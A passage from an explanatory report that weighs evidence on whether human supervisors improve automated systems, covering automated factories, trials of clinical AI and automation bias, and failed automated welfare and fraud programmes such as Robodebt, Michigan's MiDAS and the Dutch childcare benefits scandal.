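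*Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance* (MacDuffie, 1995) used a survey of 62 car assembly plants from 1989 and 1990. Plants that combined low stocks of spare parts with teamwork, training and other policies to win workers' commitment had higher productivity and quality than traditional mass-production plants. Low stocks make problems harder to hide, so workers have to solve them. But the study measured ordinary performance, not recovery from a breakdown, and factory automation has changed a great deal since 1990. The study also can't isolate the value of manual skill, because the benefits came from the whole combination of policies.

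The European Commission promotes "Industry 5.0", a vision of manufacturing that aims to make factories more sustainable, resilient and centred on their workers. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on factory systems that would adapt to workers' fatigue and mental load and let workers respond. The review found that the proposed frameworks are largely theoretical and that factory scheduling software still tends to model people as resources that work at a fixed speed. For now, companies that keep people for resilience rely mainly on experience and case histories.

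### Factories that run almost without people

Full automation looks most attractive where a factory makes a narrow range of products in large numbers. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has used robots to build other robots since 2001, and its machines can reportedly run unattended for up to thirty days. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 with a planned output of about ten million phones a year. The company says the key processes are fully automated and run around the clock. Such plants are called "dark factories" because they can run without lighting.

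Fully automated factories have advantages in routine production. A camera can inspect every part to the same standard day and night, and a robot can't crush anyone if nobody works near it. When a measurement falls outside its limits, the control system can reject the part, adjust the machine or stop the line. Xiaomi says its software can also diagnose faults and improve the process. But if a sensor gives wrong readings, the line may go on making bad parts that pass inspection.

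Even a factory that can run unattended for thirty days needs people to maintain its equipment. In *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (2012), John Markoff of the New York Times described a Philips factory in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers. It had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a Chinese factory doing the same work by hand.

A plant like this can fully automate the assembly of each shaver, with no person deciding whether to fit a part, and still depend on people for repairs and new models. In an outage, it would have far too few technicians to do the robots' work by hand. The realistic fallback is a stock of finished goods, a spare line or another factory. That may be adequate for shavers, since customers can wait a week for one. The public claims about FANUC and Xiaomi come mainly from the companies and concern normal operation, not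 recovery from unexpected faults.

Robots that can do several jobs might make full automation less rigid. In its November 2026 announcement *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its AI models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Handling parts in a real factory is harder than in a laboratory demonstration, but the test didn't cover assembling cars or running a line through a breakdown.

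Suppose a robot handles 1,000 parts in a shift and fails with 40 of them. Its success rate doesn't show how serious those failures were. A dropped part that the robot detects and picks up again might delay work by a few seconds, while a wrong part that it packs without detecting the error could stop the line later or end up in a car.

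## Do clinicians improve on medical AI, or does it do better alone?

Medical researchers can randomly assign which patients or doctors get AI, so they can compare supervised and unsupervised machines fairly, which is rarely possible with factory records. Most of their trials measure accuracy on ordinary cases, though, so they provide better evidence about reliability than about resilience.

### A hybrid that worked

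Screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or a procedure that used AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or less, and two read each one that scored 10. On examinations that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to read the images before switching on these marks, although they could see the risk score throughout. They had to recall women whose examinations were in the highest-risk 1 per cent for further tests,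 unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Every examination therefore had at least one human reader, and the program could not decide by itself whether to recall a woman, which made the radiologist a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

The figures in the table come from Hernström and colleagues; from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026); and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. False alarms are recalls that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

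| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Cancers found between screenings fell by 12 per cent, but the plausible range runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show only that AI support was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure, and the upper limit of 18 per cent just meets that standard. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis,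 the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

The trial used one AI program, one make of mammography machine and sixteen radiologists, most of them very experienced. But results from other countries are similar. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in the Danish national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, and a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomised trial.

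MASAI did not test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists added anything to it. The closest evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a study summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 4 per cent more cancers, and AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. The radiologist may have added something, but the margins of error overlap. The comparison also has to include false alarms, since a program can always find more cancers by raising more of them.

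### Adding a person to a better machine

AI can help a clinician even where the clinician doesn't help the AI. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

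The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified photographs of birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone.

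Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, supervisors stop improving ordinary decisions at about the point where the machine becomes better at the task than they are.

The experiments may underrate people, because most gave them little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. Explanations of the AI's output seemed to help when people also got feedback (0.30 above the better of the person or the AI alone) and to do harm when they didn't (0.31 below). No study deliberately varied the feedback, so other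 differences between the studies could explain this result.

Clinics don't always give good feedback. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a mammogram may not find out for two years, and may never be told.

### Trials with language models

Large language models often beat doctors on written cases, which has made the question more pressing. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to it scored 76 per cent, and doctors without it scored 74 per cent.

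Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close that gap by changing how physicians worked with the AI. GPT-4 and the physician each analysed the case, and the program then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The 70 American physicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they saw the AI's analysis after giving their own, and 85 per cent when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted score, so the new design removed most of the gap but the physicians still didn't improve on the AI.

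The trial also found that the physician's answers can influence the AI's, making it a less independent check on the physician. In a sample of cases where the AI worked first, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when the physician's answers were entered first.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) tested the newer model GPT-5.4 with 101 American generalists, who each wrote treatment plans for six cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice. The physicians wrote better plans with AI help, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. In the chats, the AI made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians then left out of their plans. Had they added all of them, their plans would have outscored both what they actually wrote and the AI as they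 had used it, so the physicians did know things that the AI missed.

It is still unsafe to follow the AI blindly. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, mostly because the AI failed to recommend something important.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then saw the answers of a program called CORA, along with the medical sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. About 87.5 per cent of CORA's own answers were correct on the subset of 192 questions for which the published figures allow the calculation.

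Doctors can still be far better than a specialised AI system. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a 2025 randomised trial, physicians wrote reports on electrical tests of nerves and muscles. They scored 0.94 out of 1 both with and without AI drafts, while the AI alone scored 0.70. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, found no significant difference between physicians with the AI and the AI alone, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a large advantage for either.

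| Task and source | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written diagnostic cases, ordinary GPT-4 (Sánchez) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Written diagnostic cases, customised GPT-4 (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Dermatology questions, CORA (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% (subset) |
| Nerve and muscle test reports (*AI-Based EMG Reporting*) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

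*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports, from 52 clinical studies, that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician working with AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors took the argument further in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their view that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, putting a doctor in or on the loop is likely to make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Two of the four have a commercial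 interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their reading of the trials could still be right, but nearly all of their evidence comes from written or simulated cases, which is a bigger weakness than the commercial interest.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

A doctor who works with AI can fail by accepting its mistakes or by rejecting its correct answers. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) demonstrated the first failure. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 45.5 per cent.

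The obvious remedies have had mixed success. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), visual explanations did not protect clinicians from systematically biased recommendations either.

Citations may even make matters worse. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 decisions in which a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that a source did. The numbers are small, but the physicians gave up a correct answer in about a third of these decisions. The earlier benefits office example assumed that a supervisor would catch 80 per cent of a program's errors in a shock, which looks generous by comparison.

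The same physicians also made the opposite mistake, failing to adopt the correct answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong at first and CORA was right.

*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a 2025 study, reports a more extreme case. Intussusception is an emergency in which one part of a child's bowel slides into another. The AI detected 81.7 per cent of cases on X-rays, while three radiologists detected 49.7 per cent without it and 47.6 per cent with it. The AI did help them avoid false alarms, as they correctly cleared 93 per cent of children without the condition, up from 77.1 per cent. But the AI alone would have flagged most of the cases they missed while using it.

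Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) examined why this happens in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not improve accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and they double-counted evidence that they and the AI had both drawn from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these habits, a hospital should usually send a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

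A hospital that followed this advice would leave some patients entirely to AI and others entirely to clinicians, so it would need a reliable way to sort them. The right division may also differ between doctors. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes a later analysis in which AI improved some radiologists' readings and worsened others', for reasons researchers do not yet understand.

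### What the clinician knows

Written cases favour AI because somebody has already talked to the patient, examined her, decided which facts matter and typed them up. A doctor in a clinic may notice that the patient looks much sicker than her results suggest, or know from earlier visits that she stops taking any pill that makes her dizzy. In the trials by Everett and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, doctors and AI worked from the same text, so the doctors had no such advantage. Wu and colleagues also added missing details to make the cases complete enough to judge.

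The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is an exception, because it varied whether radiologists could see the patient's clinical history, which the AI's predictions did not take into account. The history made their readings more accurate. This supports the idea that people can contribute information the AI lacks, even though the same radiologists used its predictions badly. In MASAI, radiologists could also draw on such information, recalling a woman because of symptoms she had reported, regardless of the program's assessment of her images.

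Clinicians may lose this advantage, since a hospital can give an AI system the patient's history and language models can also collect it. In 159 simulated consultations that Medical Economics describes, physicians rated the history-taking of Google's AMIE system favourably in 85 per cent of cases and that of human doctors in 50 per cent. But the simulations included no physical examination and no earlier visits for a doctor to remember. To settle the matter, trials would have to compare a doctor who sees the real patient, an AI system given everything in the record, and the two working together.

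### When the computers stop

MASAI had a small outage of its own. A software failure left 342 examinations without a risk score, and radiologists read them in the standard way. This fallback was easy because the same radiologists were reading mammograms without AI for the other half of the trial. It would be harder for a screening programme that had used the AI to cut its staff. To return to full double reading, it would need about 80 per cent more readings per woman, from people who might not have worked without the AI for years. A colonoscopy study that a later section examines suggests that their unaided skill might also have declined. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, already sees some dependence. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he says in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*

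Larger outages harm patients even when skilled staff are present. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) used American Medicare records to study ransomware attacks on hospitals. The number of patients treated fell by roughly a fifth in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The harm can also spread to nearby hospitals that were not attacked. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff and colleagues, 2023) studied two such emergency departments in San Diego. Median waiting time there rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the confirmed strokes they handled rose from 22 to 47 in the four weeks of the attack and early recovery.

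These attacks disabled records and communications, so we can't tell from them what would happen if only a diagnostic AI failed. But they show that human fallback has limits, because staff needed information as well as skill, as at Norsk Hydro. A doctor who can't see test results or a list of allergies will work more slowly and make more mistakes.

Hospitals also have silent errors. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model that was already in clinical use when researchers tested it independently. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Finding this out took a study of the whole group of patients, because a doctor may notice that an alert makes no sense for one patient but can't easily tell from the bedside that the model ranks thousands of them badly.

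### Clinical AI that works alone

Some clinical AI already works without a doctor checking each result. The best-known example, originally called IDx-DR, screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises a return visit in a year. In the main trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2 per cent of those with disease above the referral threshold and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others, according to Sánchez.

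The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The software checks only for that disease, so it does not replace a full eye examination, which might also find glaucoma or a tumour. The European authorisation of ChestLink, a program for chest X-rays, lets it report by itself only on images it classes as normal, and radiologists report on the rest.

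In both cases, full automation applies mainly to the patients whom the machine clears. Suppose, for illustration, 1,000 people with diabetes have the eye test and 100 of them have disease serious enough for referral. At the accuracy measured in the trial, the software would miss about 13 of the 100 and wrongly refer about 84 of the other 900. An eye specialist would soon correct the 84 false alarms, but nobody would check the 13 missed patients again until their next screening, unless their sight got worse first.

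## Do officials catch errors that automated administration lets through?

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave staff on the county's child-welfare hotline wrong risk scores for real families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how staff treated the wrong scores, which no researcher could have given them deliberately.

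### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A call worker hears an allegation of abuse or neglect and decides whether to screen the call in, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its call workers a program that uses hundreds of pieces of data about a family, including earlier welfare cases and criminal records. For each child, it predicts how likely somebody is to report the child again and how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home. It turns these predictions into scores from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the call.

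If any child scored 18 or more for removal from home, the program labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still drop it, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

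| What the worker saw | Share of calls screened in |
|---|---|
| Any "mandatory" label | 66% |
| A "mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |
| A score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15 that was right or too high | about 30% |

The workers departed from wrong "mandatory" labels more often than from these labels overall, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. They did much better when the score was too low. They screened in calls that should have had the label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low. Below the top scores, they showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high. They were therefore better at finding children the program had overlooked than at sparing families a needless investigation.

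Social workers' findings on their visits support the call workers' judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15 per cent of the rest.

Besides seeing the score, the call workers had heard the call, which the program had no access to, and could look up the family's history in the county's records, where it was still correct. They didn't have to suspect a fault to depart from a wrong score, because a worker who forms her own view from good information will often end up closer to the right score than to a wrong one on the screen. They apparently never discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered it if the program had displayed the data behind each score, but might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

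Most of the scores that workers saw were equal or very close to the right ones, so the study provides less evidence about large errors. The "right" score is itself only a prediction, and the study mainly measured screening decisions, not whether children came to harm. The workers had also learned the job before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

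### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the kinds of checks that had helped in Allegheny County. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income benefit recipients declared with their tax records. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only started an inquiry. According to the text of a later royal commission, reproduced by barnoldlaw (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply more specific pay information.

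From July 2015 the department instead took a person's income figure from the tax office, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) calls this income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. In January she stops working to study and claims a benefit, correctly declaring no earnings. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each and to have hidden A$13,000 while on the benefit. A compliance officer who asked for her payslips would see that she had stopped work. An expert witness to the royal commission, writing for Austaxpolicy, points out that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard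 full-time hours, particularly students.

Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure. If they didn't explain the difference, which sometimes required payslips from years earlier, the system raised a debt. *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*, in Accountants Daily, quotes the commission as saying the aim was to reduce and preferably "obviate" human involvement on the department's side.

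The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officials would have needed more than 21 years to reach all 433,000. Manual checking would have limited the damage simply by being slow, but it would also have left more genuine overpayments undiscovered.

The scheme ran until November 2019, although people outside the department had caught the error long before. According to the Federal Court of Australia, a tribunal that heard individual appeals had rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, and the government had received legal advice that the practice was unlawful. In September 2019 the solicitor-general advised that averaged tax data alone could not show that a person had been overpaid, as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal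 commission final report* recounts.

Each tribunal ruling could correct one person's debt, but the department went on using the same method for everybody else. In Hollnagel's terms, the tribunal responded but the department didn't learn. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed this failure in several recommendations. It wanted the department to consult frontline staff about new programs and bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and it asked the government to consider setting up a body to audit automated decisions.

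Repayment and compensation took longer still. A court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. New evidence from the royal commission led to a second settlement, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, almost eleven years after the scheme began.

The lack of caseworkers does not fully explain all this. Officials had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, as the commission's text on Self-Employed Australia indicates, and a caseworker ordered to treat averages as proof would have produced the same debts. Something similar happened in Michigan.

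### Fraud by default in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that relied on two bad inferences to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims.

The first was a version of averaging, an "income-spreading" formula described in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, which divided a person's earnings over a quarter equally between its weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost her job and claimed benefits in March would seem to have worked while claiming.

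The second concerned intent. A person commits fraud only by deliberately misleading the agency, and MiDAS had no way to determine whether someone had done so. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS sent a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. If the person didn't reply within 10 or 14 days, it found that she had committed fraud. It also found fraud if she ticked certain answers, even if she said the mistake was unintentional. It then issued the notices and, if she didn't appeal within 30 days, demanded the money. If she still didn't pay, it could intercept her tax refund, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

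One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, had stopped claiming benefits in 2013 and didn't answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account in 2014. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

The agency's reasons for later reversing its findings show what a caseworker could have checked. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in an interim review of cases with some staff involvement, 72 per cent of reversals concerned wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. A weekly breakdown from the employer would have settled these, although the agency said employers were often reluctant to provide one. Another 15 per cent followed staff reaching the claimant and learning something new. In 5 per cent there had been no overpayment,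 so there could have been no fraud.

The full review covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| | Decided by the program | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |

The 93 per cent error rate that news reports often give comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). A reversal also didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. In most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone.

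The findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often as the others. That is some evidence for human review, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The findings that involved an investigator still had an error rate of 44 per cent, which is terrible for accusations of fraud. The main reason seems to be that staff who decided cases could use the same rules as the program, including the rule that silence meant fraud, so they didn't provide an independent check.

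It was sometimes unclear afterwards whether a person had made the decision. An agency witness thought an examiner had decided the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the case log contained the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, and the case had moved through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review each of the program's recommendations and to require a manager's approval if the examiner disagreed, much like the arrangement in Allegheny County. But CSG also recommended averaging earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant gave better information, and it urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. In hindsight, the staff's reluctance looks more like good judgement than a problem.

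### Appeals and slow repairs

Claimants in Michigan could have a human review their case. They could ask the agency to reconsider, go to an administrative judge, and then pursue several further levels of appeal, according to the appeals court's opinion in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. Judges who heard such cases were a good check, upholding only 8 per cent of the agency's findings of misrepresentation, according to the state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

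But few cases reached them. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals, about 7 per cent of the total. Some people never saw the accusation because it went to an old address or to an online account they no longer used. People who did appeal could still lose money while they waited. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court of Michigan described how Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910. The agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015 and did not declare its findings void until September.

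The agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months, because employees had told her the system was finding fraud too often, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 ruling published by FindLaw. A senior official testified that his advice against the fraud rules had not been followed.

The agency finished its review two years later. By early 2019 it had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, but about 500 others had not yet claimed theirs, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

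Refunds didn't undo the other effects. Some people had lost homes or cars or gone bankrupt, and a lawsuit over such losses ended only in January 2024, when a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Many others couldn't join because the class was limited to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*).

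### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed individual cases, but the harm was at least as severe. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program to score parents' applications for childcare allowance by risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the program's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no information about why a score was high. Unlike the Allegheny call workers, they had no separate account of the case, such as a telephone call, to compare with the score.

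People and rules, rather than the program, caused much of the harm. If parents had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs themselves, or couldn't document the payment, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Officials also suspected whole groups of parents because they had used the same childminding agency, and stopped their payments before establishing what any one family had done.

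The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. One of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, warned in 2017 that it had acted wrongly in one of these group investigations and should compensate the parents, but her superiors didn't follow her advice. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

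The Dutch officials could stop a case, so they were in the loop by any definition. But they had no reason to doubt the score, and no rule let them treat a missing receipt as only a missing receipt. The next section covers how a system's design and legal rules can restrict discretion in this way.

### Which advice do officials follow?

The scandal suggests that an official may accept a program's warning about someone more readily if it matches a prejudice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people follow advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it doesn't, which they call selective adherence.

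Researchers ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people made a decision about school staff with the help of a prediction that other evidence contradicted. Participants who were told that an algorithm had made the prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who were told that a human expert had. A second experiment with 904 people gave the same result, but also found selective adherence, meaning that participants followed the advice more often when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

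The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no extra deference to the algorithm, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the childcare scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may explain the result, but civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways, or take more care in a survey than when they are busy at work.

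In these experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. The results are therefore narrower than the common reading, which is that officials don't suffer from automation bias. An official who follows wrong advice from both would show no automation bias on this measure, but would still let the program's errors through. The mammography experiment described earlier measured how much accuracy fell when the advice was wrong, which is closer to what an organisation needs to know.

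Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *"Just Like I Thought"*, found similar selectivity among 124 Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed an AI recommendation more when it matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendation made no difference. This selectivity is reassuring when the officer is right and the program is wrong, but if the recommendation matches an officer's mistaken suspicion, the officer will only become surer of it.

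### Officials' own errors

Any comparison with automation also has to count the errors officials make without a machine's help. American immigration judges, who are Justice Department employees, are one example. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88 per cent.

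People can also add bias when they override a program. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could depart from a risk score. The judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black, which helped to widen the racial gap in detention. In Maryland, where clerical mistakes sometimes distorted the recommended sentence, judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The Allegheny call workers also caught errors in one direction better than in the other.

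Introducing the program didn't seem to make racial differences worse in Allegheny County itself. The share of calls that workers screened in fell slightly for black children and rose slightly for white children. Workers also became somewhat better at choosing which calls to investigate. The share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63 to 56 per cent, while the overall share of calls screened in stayed at about 45 per cent. So the program probably improved workers' decisions overall, and the workers limited the damage from its faults.

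A program's errors are easier to trace than an official's because they are uniform. Once Michigan accepted that its rules were wrong, it could list and review every case decided under them. An asylum seeker who came before the harsher judge in Miami had no comparable remedy, because no single faulty rule connected her case to the others. But the same uniformity allowed MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people in under two years, and neither Michigan nor Australia stopped when the first errors were found.

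## How does the design of a system limit the judgement of the person overseeing it?

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and penalties. They have too little time and face too many unusual cases to apply every rule as written, so they develop routines. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended. If an agency turns the routines into software, somebody other than the caseworker decides what the policy means in practice.

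### From the counter to the software

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two Dutch agencies. The officials who awarded student grants originally knew many of the applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. This freedom also allowed them to be unfair. A head of department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

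In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a detailed new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided each application. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

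Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the next stage, a system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data and the staff maintain the system without handling individual cases. Discretion has moved to software designers and legal specialists, who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to link. For example, the designers of the student grant system had to choose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected that reading.

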